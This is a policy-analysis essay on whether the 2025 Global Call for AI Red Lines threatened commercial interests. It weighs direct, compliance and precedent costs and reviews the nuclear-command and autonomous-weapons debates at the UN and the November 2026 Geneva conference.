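# Whether the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines threatened any commercial interest

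## What the Call asked governments to prohibit

The Global Call for AI Red Lines (the Call) is an open letter whose signatories ask governments to agree, by the end of 2026, on international prohibitions of certain uses and behaviours of artificial intelligence (AI). Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it on 22 September 2025 at the high-level meeting for the United Nations' 80th anniversary. Three organisations started the Call. The French Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in Paris, does technical research and advises on policy. The Future Society, also a non-profit, advises American, European and other policymakers on AI governance. The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, at the University of California, Berkeley, works on the theory of AI systems that act on human preferences.

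More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines at its launch, according to the organisers' press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). Ten were Nobel laureates, among them the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Nine were former heads of state or ministers, such as Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. Members of the European Parliament also signed (Armangau, *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders*, 2025), as did a few employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By July 2026 there were more than 300 individual signatories and 90 organisations. The presidents and prime ministers who signed had all left office, so the letter was a petition to governments and did not commit any of them.

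The text is about 180 words long and begins by listing the risks of engineered pandemics, widespread disinformation, large-scale manipulation of people including children, threats to security, mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations. The signatories then warn that human control over AI will become harder to keep in the coming years, and they ask for "clear and verifiable red lines" with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The red lines should build on existing international frameworks and companies' existing promises, and they should hold every provider of advanced AI to the same thresholds. The request for enforcement was the ambitious part, since three earlier AI summits, in Britain, South Korea and France, had produced only non-binding pledges, according to PBS's *Watch live day 3 of the 2025 United Nations General Assembly* (2025).

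The letter itself contains no red lines. On the campaign's question-and-answer page, the organisers define a red line as a specific prohibition of an AI use or behaviour too dangerous to permit under any circumstances, and give examples. They add that the campaign endorses no particular red line, that scientists and diplomats will have to work out the definitions, and that the answers on the page may not reflect every signatory's views. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* made fun of the lack of specifics in its title.

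The mockery is a little unfair, since a coalition this wide probably could not have agreed on a list. But the vagueness makes it impossible to say what the Call as a whole would have cost businesses. Governments could have answered it with a treaty of two or three prohibitions, none of them taken from the examples. Only the examples are definite enough for anyone to ask what they would have cost, and even they are only sketched in a sentence or two each.

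The letter sets a deadline of the end of 2026 for a working agreement, but on the question-and-answer page the organisers describe a more modest outcome for that year, either a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomes a set of red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint statement by willing ministers that opens negotiations for a binding treaty. Neither would have reduced any company's revenue in 2026. Any costs would have come from the treaty that was supposed to follow. For that treaty the organisers want a clear list of prohibitions, verification that auditors can check, and an independent body to oversee it. National regulators would license advanced AI systems, audit them and punish violations. Computerworld's *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance* shows how quickly the trade press saw the Call as a matter of business costs.

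### Uses and behaviours

The organisers sort their examples into prohibited human uses of AI and prohibited behaviours of AI systems. Who would bear the cost of a prohibition depends on which type it is.

A use red line restricts what people and organisations do with AI. A red line on mass surveillance, for example, would forbid an authority from using facial recognition software to track the public at large. The software's maker would lose authorities as customers for that purpose, but it could still sell the software for unlocking phones, even though the same software may well be able to follow a person across a city.

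A behavioural red line binds the developer because it concerns the system itself. On the day of the launch, supporters of the Call published *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* on OECD.AI, a policy website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. It uses help with biological weapons as its example. Under this red line, a system must refuse every request for such help, including "jailbreaks", prompts devised to get around its safety training. If the system helps anyway, the developer has failed, whatever the user intended. The supporters also want developers to prove before release that their systems will not cross the line. Unlike a use red line, which burdens only one market, a behavioural red line therefore burdens the whole product, including the copies that go to customers with no interest in pathogens.

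The division between uses and behaviours is not clean. The organisers list human impersonation as a use, but the supporters' post bars people from directing a system to impersonate a person and also bars systems from claiming to be one. Malicious cyber use is listed as a behaviour despite its name, and the prohibition covers an act of release, which people carry out. Asking whom each example would bind is safer than relying on its heading.

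Governments have so far mostly prohibited uses of AI rather than capabilities, at least outside the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer of the most capable models. Prohibitions there concern what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. These governments may have focused on uses less out of conviction than because they cannot license or tax the companies that build the models. The survey leaves out the United States and China, where most of those companies are.

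### The eight examples of September 2025

The table gives the examples from the question-and-answer page of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, with the cyber example in its original short form.

| Example | Listed as | What the prohibition would cover | Precedent the organisers cite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear command and control | use | Delegating to AI systems the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or "critical command-and-control decisions" | Agreement between the US and China, 2024 |
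| Lethal autonomous weapons | use | Deploying or using weapons that kill people "without meaningful human control and clear human accountability" | None |
| Mass surveillance | use | Using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance | UNESCO recommendation, 2021, adopted by 193 states |
| Human impersonation | use | Using or deploying systems that "deceive users into believing they are interacting with a human" | None |
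| Malicious cyber use | behaviour | The "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure" | None |
| Weapons of mass destruction | behaviour | Deploying systems that help to develop such weapons, or that violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons | The two treaties |
| Autonomous self-replication | behaviour | Developing or deploying systems able to copy or "significantly" improve themselves "without explicit human authorization" | Joint statement by Chinese and American scientists |
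| Termination principle | behaviour | Developing systems that "cannot be immediately terminated if meaningful human control over them is lost" | Universal Guidelines for AI, 2018 |

Social scoring means rating people by their conduct and treating them better or worse accordingly. A cyberoffensive agent is an AI system that attacks computers and networks with little or no human direction. The Universal Guidelines for AI are a civil-society document supported by hundreds of experts. Among the precedents, the weapons treaties bind the states that joined them, but UNESCO's recommendation and the statement by scientists are not legally binding.

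Most of the Call's example prohibitions would apply only when a system is used, deployed or released. The two exceptions, self-replication and the termination principle, cover development, so a company could breach them before it had sold anything.

The signatories name mass unemployment among the risks, but none of the organisers' examples in the table would stop employers from replacing staff with AI, or developers from selling AI for that purpose. A red line against this would have restricted the sale of AI as a substitute for labour, which would probably have been expensive.

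The page has changed since the launch, so its list needs to be checked against press reports from September 2025. Computerworld named every example except weapons of mass destruction, seven of the eight, and quoted the cyber example as a single clause, worded as in the table. Jackson's *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (2025), written the day after the launch, includes the ability to develop chemical weapons among the behaviours, next to self-replication. This paraphrase confirms the subject of the missing example but not its exact wording. AFP's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) lists nuclear arsenals, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, social scoring, cyberattacks and impersonation. Neither AFP nor Jackson lists a prohibition concerning children or persuasion.

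### How the list grew

By July 2026 the page had ten examples, two of them new. The first, on children's safety, would forbid using AI to generate child sexual abuse material or to facilitate "hidden or manipulative interactions with minors". It also calls for a child-rights assessment before the release of any child-facing system and continuous monitoring afterwards. The second would forbid deploying systems that are more persuasive than human experts and are used to manipulate large populations, for instance in an election.

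The organisers also lengthened the cyber example. It now covers, at a minimum, mass password-phishing attacks that a novice could run; attacks on well-defended infrastructure that an AI system carries out alone, from reconnaissance to damage; and finding and exploiting unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, published on launch day, already included child sexual abuse material as an example, and the letter mentions the manipulation of children. Manipulation and children's safety then came first among the risk areas in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026). According to the organisers, both themes came up independently at every workshop they held after the launch.

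For a test of cost the choice between the two lists matters a great deal. Child sexual abuse material has no legitimate market to lose, but an assessment before every release of a child-facing product is a recurring expense for ordinary companies that sell ordinary chatbots and toys. A rule on superhuman persuasion comes close to advertising, depending on what counts as manipulation. And security firms earn money by finding software flaws quickly, which the longer cyber example touches unless negotiators write an exception for defenders. Anyone who priced the list of July 2026 would find more commercial interests in its way than the list of September 2025 ever threatened, and would then be explaining the first reactions of companies and governments by prohibitions that nobody had yet proposed to them. So the eight original examples are the right ones to test. (A government that made up its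 mind in the summer of 2026 could of course have read the longer list, and for such late decisions the additions count.)

The World Economic Forum (2025) published a list of red lines in March, six months before the Call. Both cover weapons, surveillance and impersonation, but the Forum's list also includes a red line against defaming real people, which the Call's organisers left out. To comply with that red line, a developer would have to guarantee that its system never makes a false and damaging statement about anyone. This would affect nearly everything a general-purpose chatbot writes.

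As of August 2026, there was no international agreement on which AI capabilities to prohibit, and Schwab and colleagues still described one as being in the future. In September, Clarke (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that laureates who had met in July were again asking for a treaty on AI in nuclear weapons operations, the subject of the Call's first example.

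From the first week, some commentators assumed that red lines of this kind would slow the AI industry down or cost it money. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) called it unlikely that the United States and China would "pause their full-steam-ahead approaches" to enact them, and Jackson wrote that AI companies resist outside oversight because they believe their growth depends on the freedom to innovate. But few of the Call's eight examples look at first sight like something a company sells. Nuclear launch authority is not a consumer product, for instance, and no developer advertises a model that its owner cannot switch off.

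## What it means for a prohibition to threaten a commercial interest

A prohibition can cost a company money in three ways, two of which can apply even if the company sells nothing the prohibition forbids. Suppose a town bans the sale of fireworks to children. A toy shop loses the money children used to spend on fireworks. This is a direct cost, the revenue a company loses because it may no longer sell a product or service. The shop must also check its customers' ages, and it turns away some adults who forgot their identification. This is a compliance cost, the spending, delay and lost usefulness that come with showing that one follows a rule. Finally, the ban may make the council more likely to ban fireworks for everyone later. The expected loss from such wider rules is a precedent cost.

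Direct cost and precedent cost are easy to confuse when nobody yet sells the banned product. A ban on a medicine still in testing has a direct cost, because the ban by itself would destroy income the drug company was counting on, even though the medicine has earned nothing so far. With precedent cost, the company loses nothing until somebody makes a second decision. So a ban on a product that nobody sells or plans to sell has no direct cost, and companies have only the inspections and the next rule to worry about.

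A prohibition can cost companies money even if it bans nothing they sell, because they may have to pay for inspections. If a treaty forbade food companies to use a poison that none of them uses, they would lose no sales, but if it also required a laboratory test of every batch, they would have to pay for the tests. The audits proposed for the Call's treaty would likewise impose some cost on AI developers, even if the red lines took no product off the market. The amount would depend largely on whether developers had to prove compliance before release.

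### The baseline

Estimating any of these costs requires a baseline, which is what would happen without the red line, given what law, company policy and the market already rule out. If a country already punishes the sale of a product, an international prohibition prevents no lawful sales there, though it may bring new inspectors. If no customer wants the product, the prohibition prevents no sales either.

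Existing law is a poor baseline where nobody enforces it. Companies that profit from breaking an unenforced law would lose revenue if inspectors enforced a red line against the same conduct. That loss counts as a threat to a commercial interest, even though the revenue came from breaking the law, because it would give the companies a motive to resist. The baseline also varies by country, so the same red line can cost companies more in some countries than in others, where it may cost them nothing.

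The baseline also includes company policy, including voluntary safety commitments. A red line that repeats these commitments costs a company little at first, but it removes the freedom to drop them later, which is worth something to a company that might want to. A company that already keeps the rule may also gain when its competitors have to keep it too. Melnick, in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998), recalls that American makers of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, endorsed the Montreal Protocol restricting these chemicals once they saw that it could bring them windfall profits. They were slow to endorse it, and Congress later taxed the windfall away.

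### How one prohibition can lead to another

Legal scholars have studied precedent cost as the "slippery slope." Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) uses the term for every case in which decision A, which you might like, materially raises the probability that others will make decision B, which you oppose. A and B need not resemble each other. Even if a sensible line exists between them, the risk depends on whether later decision-makers are likely to draw it.

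*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* raises an objection from the standpoint of rational choice, asking why we shouldn't make the good decision now and refuse the bad one when it comes. Volokh answers that different people make the two decisions. A company that could accept a narrow red line has no vote on whether it is later widened.

He gives the example of a city that is considering cameras on its street lamps. Of the voters, 20% want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition or archives, and 60% want cameras with both. But 30% of the people in the last two groups think cameras cost too much, so a proposal for the full system fails with 42%, while plain cameras pass with 56%. A few years later, the city has paid for the cameras and cost is no longer an objection. Face recognition then passes with 60%, although nobody has changed their mind about surveillance. The voters who wanted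 only plain cameras have helped bring about the result they liked least.

An AI inspectorate could have the same effect as the cameras. Volokh recommends spotting such slopes by asking what information, tools, experience and legal power a measure gives the government. The treaty that the Call's organisers describe, with its licences and audits, would provide some of each. A regulator that already audited every advanced model for help with biological weapons could cheaply add a check for something else. A developer with no interest in biological weapons might reasonably dislike the audit for that reason.

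Other mechanisms work through politics. People who think a ban unwise may still want it strictly enforced once it exists, because they dislike contempt for the law even more. Legislators also take a campaign's victory as a sign of its strength. After the US House of Representatives passed a gun-control bill in 1991, one newspaper hoped that the momentum would bring higher fees and closer monitoring of dealers. Another mechanism is legal precedent, which according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Equality Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* generally means that the justification for one decision would also justify another. If governments defend a red line on self-replication by arguing that humans must stay in control of AI, the same argument applies to much more than self-replication.

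Compliance cost can add to precedent cost. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* points out that a narrow rule may not last if it is burdensome to apply. Its example is the US Supreme Court, which came within one vote of abandoning the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test for obscenity seemed so hard to administer. That change would have meant less regulation. A red line that proved too difficult to inspect might likewise be replaced by a blanket ban or dropped altogether.

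A first step can even make the wider rule less likely. Blocking a modest measure sometimes angers the public and brings on a harsher one, in which case the modest measure would have protected the company. Legislators can also build in a barrier to the wider rule. Volokh thinks that a constitutional right to own guns makes gun registration easier to accept, because owners have less reason to fear confiscation. The equivalent in a treaty might be a clause requiring every member's consent to add a prohibition.

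### A worked example

A hypothetical firm with $10 billion in annual revenue faces a ban on a product it does not sell, so its direct cost is zero. Complying costs $30 million. The firm also believes the ban creates a 5% chance of a wider rule that would take 10% of its revenue, or $1 billion. Its precedent cost is 5% of $1 billion, or $50 million, so the ban's total expected cost is $80 million.

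The 5% must be the increase in probability that the ban causes. If the firm saw a 10% chance of the wider rule without the ban and a 15% chance with it, the right figure would be 5 percentage points. Using the full 15% would triple the estimated precedent cost, because it would include the 10% risk that existed without the ban.

| Rise in the chance of the wider rule | Precedent cost | Total expected cost | Precedent cost as share of total |
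| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | $0 | $30 million | 0% |
| 1 point | $10 million | $40 million | 25% |
| 5 points | $50 million | $80 million | 63% |
| 10 points | $100 million | $130 million | 77% |
| 20 points | $200 million | $230 million | 87% |

A campaigner who thinks the ban makes the wider rule 1 percentage point more likely would put the ban's expected cost at $40 million. A lobbyist who thinks it makes the rule 20 points more likely would put the cost at $230 million, and neither could use the firm's accounts to prove the other wrong. If the ban made the wider rule 3 points less likely, the expected cost would be zero.

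The arithmetic is crude. A firm that loses $1 billion of revenue also saves what it would have spent to earn it, so the true loss is smaller. But the example covers only one year, and a wider rule would probably last longer, which would add to the loss.

### When precedent cost explains nothing

The total depends so heavily on a guess about precedent cost that anyone who wants a large number can get one. A company could allege precedent cost even against a rule on safety helmets. This is a serious problem for the economic explanation, the claim that no red-line agreement exists because the prohibitions would have cost too much money. If a red line turns out to have no direct cost and a trivial compliance cost, a defender of the explanation can still reply that companies feared the rules that might follow, and no fact about the red line itself could refute that reply. The same fear could also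 be used to explain opposition to rules that companies in fact accepted.

In a 1985 article quoted by The Incidental Economist, a health-policy blog, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer called many slippery slope claims "widely exaggerated" and asked readers to view them sceptically. As an example of a slope that exists only in theory, the blog notes that the American government's taxing power would allow an income tax of 100%, but no government has any reason to impose one. Schauer did not reject such arguments altogether. *The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope* reports that he thought the many exaggerated claims made it possible for "the cognoscenti to sneer" at all of them.

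*Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* goes further and applies this reasoning to slippery slope arguments themselves. They rely on people being bad at keeping to distinctions. If so, people will also be bad at telling good slope arguments from bad ones, and should not use any. That seems too strong, given that Volokh's voters slide without making any error of reasoning. But people do find slope arguments persuasive "even when argumentative details are vague or absent", as *Living on a Slippery Slope* puts it, and this presumably applies to company executives too.

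Volokh concedes that one can always shout "Slippery slope!", and he asks for a concrete mechanism and a plausible account of the steps. Explaining what companies did also requires evidence of what they believed. The best evidence would be a document from the time in which a company names the wider rule it fears and says how the red line would make that rule more likely. It would also help to know why the company accepted other rules that could have led to wider ones just as easily. Without such evidence, precedent cost is only a possibility, and the sum should exclude the $50 million in the example.

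### Who resists, and when it works

People fight a cost harder when fewer of them share it. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that members of a large group will mostly leave the lobbying to others, because each benefits whether or not he helps and his own help would hardly change the result. In an industry of a few firms, each has enough at stake to act, and a very large firm with an interest of its own is a "group of one". Olson cites an index of American lobbying reports from the late 1940s in which 825 of 1,247 organisations represented business.

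Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, while a red line might protect everyone from an engineered pandemic. Olson's reasoning therefore suggests that the developers should be much better organised than the public. But he also says that an industry's disproportionate power over questions of particular importance to itself does not imply that business as a whole has such power over broad national questions. A treaty on AI and weapons could easily be one of those broad questions.

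The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted regulation by how widely its costs and benefits fall. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, a review of a book that Wilson edited, summarises the scheme:

| | Benefits fall on many | Benefits fall on few |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Costs fall on many | Majoritarian politics | Client politics |
| Costs fall on few | Entrepreneurial politics | Interest group politics |

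A red line that costs a few developers money and makes everyone safer is an example of entrepreneurial politics, so called because someone has to mobilize an inattentive public. The textbook *No Free Lunch* predicts too little regulation in such cases, because the few who would pay have a strong incentive to become informed and fight it.

American environmental law fits this prediction poorly. Melnick describes how reformers forced firms to spend enormous sums on pollution control, even though clean air is a standard example of a benefit spread thinly across everyone. Environmental groups named the legislators with the worst records "The Dirty Dozen", and members of Congress came to dread the label. Concentrated losses therefore make resistance likely but don't guarantee that it succeeds.

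Wilson's scheme also concerns costs as people perceive them, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson*. DeLong relays another scholar's question about what happens under the scheme when nobody knows who will bear the costs. The Call put companies in roughly that position because its definitions were still open. A developer might have feared a red line that would have cost it nothing, or ignored an expensive one.

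### The economic explanation as four premises

For the economic explanation to be true of a particular red line, all of the following must hold:

1. Cost: the red line would have cost someone money, over and above the baseline.
2. Awareness: those who would have paid saw this.
3. Resistance: they, or a government on their behalf, resisted the red line.
4. Decisiveness: without that resistance, there would have been an agreement.

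To refute the premise about cost, one would show that law, policy or the market already excludes the forbidden conduct, that inspection is cheap, and that nobody can point to a credible route to a wider rule. Awareness is harder to disprove. If companies' internal papers, filings and consultation replies discuss other regulation at length and never mention the red line, that is fair evidence against it. (A company might also resist because it wrongly believes that a red line is expensive. That would be an explanation by error, and the remedy would be a clearer text.)

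Public support for a prohibition from the companies that would have borne its cost is evidence that they did not resist it, at least if they did not lobby against it in private. Their silence is weaker evidence that they did not resist. If the invented firm sees a 1% chance that a ban costing it $80 million will be adopted, its expected loss from doing nothing is $800,000, and it may sensibly use its lobbyists for other work.

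A firm's opposition may not be decisive even when the other conditions are met. Suppose the invented firm lobbies against the ban, while two of the negotiating governments refuse to admit foreign inspectors to their military laboratories. There would be no treaty even without the lobbying. The ban had a cost, and the firm saw it and resisted, but the economic explanation for the treaty's failure is still false. It is false even if the lobbying alone would have been enough to prevent the treaty, because the governments' refusal would have prevented it anyway.

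Melnick warns that a group may gain from a regulation without having brought it about. Similarly, a company that would have lost from a red line did not necessarily stop it. An agreement can also fail without any one group being responsible. Congress considered amendments to the Clean Air Act almost continuously through the 1980s but passed none until 1990, and Melnick says that people who try to build coalitions for such laws fail far more often than they succeed. Wilson doubted that a single explanation of regulatory politics would be any more helpful than a single explanation of disease.

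The best evidence that commercial interests are not decisive would be a comparable prohibition that failed even though it cost nobody anything. Non-financial objections from governments would also count, particularly if the governments raised them before any company complained. If a government backed a red line and then withdrew its support after hearing from its developers, that would be evidence that commercial interests are decisive.

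## Nuclear launch, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance

Three of the eight examples that the Call's organisers gave in September 2025 concern launching nuclear weapons, killing people in war and watching whole populations, which mainly governments do. A government that accepted one of these prohibitions would give up a power, and its suppliers would lose orders. If a government objects, its motive is hard to judge, because it may be protecting its army, its arms makers or both. But the three examples differ considerably in how much companies sell for these uses, which allows some comparison.

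### Nuclear launch

The first red line would forbid governments from giving AI systems the authority to launch nuclear weapons or make critical command-and-control decisions. No company sells launch authority, which belongs to a state's political and military leaders. A president who delegated it to software would be changing the chain of command.

Companies sell equipment and software that support decisions about nuclear launch, such as radars that detect missiles, communications systems that survive an attack, and programs that sort the data and set out the options. In 2024, the US Air Force gave Sierra Nevada Corporation a contract worth about $13 billion for flying command posts from which a president could direct a nuclear war. A ban on AI launch authority would not affect that contract or any software used only for advice.

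The wording on critical decisions is less clear. Suppose a program assesses whether a radar echo is a missile, and the president has ten minutes to act on the result. The president still decides, but negotiators might count the program's assessment as a critical decision too. The supplier would then have to do some redesign and testing so that officers could check the assessment independently. This compliance cost would probably be small compared with the price of such systems.

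Existing government commitments already rule out most of what the red line on nuclear launch would forbid. The Nuclear Posture Review of 2022, the American government's official statement of nuclear policy, commits the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines cite this as the precedent, but it was only a statement, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it.

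Donald Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement as Bessent described it is much broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. The Chinese news agency Xinhua was vaguer, reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

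An interviewer asked Bessent how the United States could limit military AI together with China and still win the technology race. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he called these two very different matters. He said American laboratories had to stay ahead, but requiring a human in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". After the same summit, Trump said he was open to reasonable AI regulation, though not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Presumably he did not think the military understanding he had just reached would cause such losses.

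The nuclear powers have mostly not voted for the prohibition, even though it appears to cost almost nothing and the United States and China accept the principle. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that states maintain human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports the result of that vote and two others on military AI from the same day.

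| Subject of the resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | Nuclear-armed states against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human control over nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | 44 | France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

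The nuclear resolution had the least commercial content but met the most opposition, and Britain and France opposed only that one. If fear for arms sales had decided these votes, the resolution on autonomous weapons should have met the most opposition, since companies sell those weapons. The comparison is rough, because the nuclear resolution makes a demand while the other two mostly ask for more talks. That demand also covers whole command systems, not just the launch decision, and nuclear states are reluctant to discuss those systems with anyone. But their reluctance is about secrecy and deterrence, not company revenue.

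Some nuclear states agree that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons but don't want to secure that principle by this route. India told a UN committee in October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). In the same debate, India argued for step-by-step disarmament within a framework that applies to every state.

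### What autonomous weapons makers sell

The second red line, on weapons that kill people without meaningful human control, does concern a market. The Turkish broadcaster A News explains that a weapon is autonomous if, once someone has activated it, it selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. A military drone is not autonomous if a person steers it and decides when to fire. An autonomous weapon does not need AI, since a simple sensor can trigger an attack.

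AeroVironment, an American drone maker, reported revenue of about $821 million for the year to April 2025. In 2024 the US Army gave it a contract worth up to $990 million for the Switchblade, a small drone that circles over an area and then dives onto a target. Anduril, an American company that builds drones and the software to run them in groups, said its 2024 revenue was about $1 billion. These figures indicate the scale of the business, but they don't measure what the red line would cost it. AeroVironment says a Switchblade operator watches the drone's video, picks the target and can call off the attack. A weapon that works this way would remain legal.

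The commercial effect therefore depends on how negotiators define meaningful human control. One possible definition requires a person to approve each strike. A looser one lets a person set limits in advance, for instance by restricting the weapon to tanks within a certain square kilometre for the next hour.

| How the weapon works | If a person must approve each strike | If limits set in advance are enough |
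| --- | --- | --- |
| An operator steers it and fires | Legal | Legal |
| An operator picks the target, and the weapon finishes the approach alone | Probably legal | Legal |
| An operator sets the area, time and type of target, and the weapon chooses | Banned | Legal |
| The weapon looks for people to attack without such limits | Banned | Banned |

The second and third rows matter most commercially. Enemy jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator, so armies will pay for a drone that can finish an attack by itself. They will also pay for systems that let one operator control many drones at once, which is difficult if that operator has to approve every strike. The looser definition would permit nearly all of this business.

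Under the stricter definition, the loss depends on whether armies would still buy the drone without the banned function. Suppose a firm sells 1,000 drones a year at $100,000 each, plus $10,000 per drone for software that chooses targets. Its revenue is $110 million. If a ban removes only the software, the firm loses $10 million, or 9%. If armies also buy 30% fewer drones, it loses $33 million on those drones and $7 million in software for the rest, a total of $40 million, or 36%. Some of those armies would presumably buy other weapons instead, perhaps from the same firm.

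The Call's wording further limits the commercial loss. It covers weapons "used for killing a human", so a system that automatically shoots down missiles could stay on sale. It is less clear whether a drone that attacks vehicles could, because vehicles usually have people inside.

Existing limits on autonomous weapons are weaker than those on nuclear launch. The laws of war apply to autonomous weapons as to any others, and require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. But no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. American military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not rule out weapons that choose their own targets. Frudd reports that in September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Senator Mark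 Kelly had introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement in the use of military AI, but neither had passed by late November.

A strict red line on autonomous weapons would directly cost companies income. Some of it would be income they expect rather than income they already have, but expected income is still a commercial interest, as it is for a company with a medicine still in testing.

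### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments came closest to such a red line at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The 1980 convention has separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. They had been discussing autonomous weapons for more than ten years. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, which was also the Call's deadline.

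In September the member states had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards possible treaty talks. The text left open whether any rules would be binding. Agreement had been in doubt the day before. Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) reported that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions to a draft that most countries supported. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States wanted something closer to guidelines than to a treaty, and Russia, India and Turkey agreed. American diplomats had formally asked at least six governments for support.

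Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the November conference. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the wording through the week. Løvold favours a treaty, and his account is hostile to both Russia and the United States. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening, other delegations had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". There was also a sentence under which the new text would mainly clarify or codify existing law, and create new rules only where necessary.

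On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, but hardly anyone seemed to know what that was. The states that wanted a treaty kept making concessions, and by about 2 a.m. on Saturday they were asking only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The question of whether it would be binding had already been dropped. Russia still refused, reportedly objecting to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. An hour and a half later, the conference had removed both and agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

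Under the resulting mandate, government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. A News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity, pointing out that only a month earlier 163 states had voted in a General Assembly committee in favor of negotiating an instrument.

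### Whether the objections were commercial or military

The United States argued that a new treaty was unnecessary because the laws of war already provide a framework. It also opposes global AI governance more generally, and gave that as its reason for voting against the resolution on military AI in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Russia gave less of an argument, and delegates told one another informally that its head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

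Other countries were also opposed. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, relaying a Guardian report, lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. All of them develop AI weapons. The same report lists China, Iran and Ukraine among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction and credited the American delegates with seeking consensus, though they too were unwilling to accept a binding treaty.

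News reports have encouraged a commercial explanation for the weak outcome of UN talks on autonomous weapons. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the outcome to "big arms-producing nations like the US and Russia", and The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) added Israel. These countries do produce a lot of weapons, but countries that do so also tend to have large armies that use them, so the description fits a military motive just as well.

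China and Ukraine are awkward cases for the commercial reading. China is one of the world's great drone manufacturers, and Ukraine has built up a large drone industry during the war. If governments mainly protected their manufacturers, both should have resisted a protocol. (Ukraine is awkward for the military reading as well, since few armies need these weapons more. Being open to a protocol is also cheap when Russia is certain to block it.)

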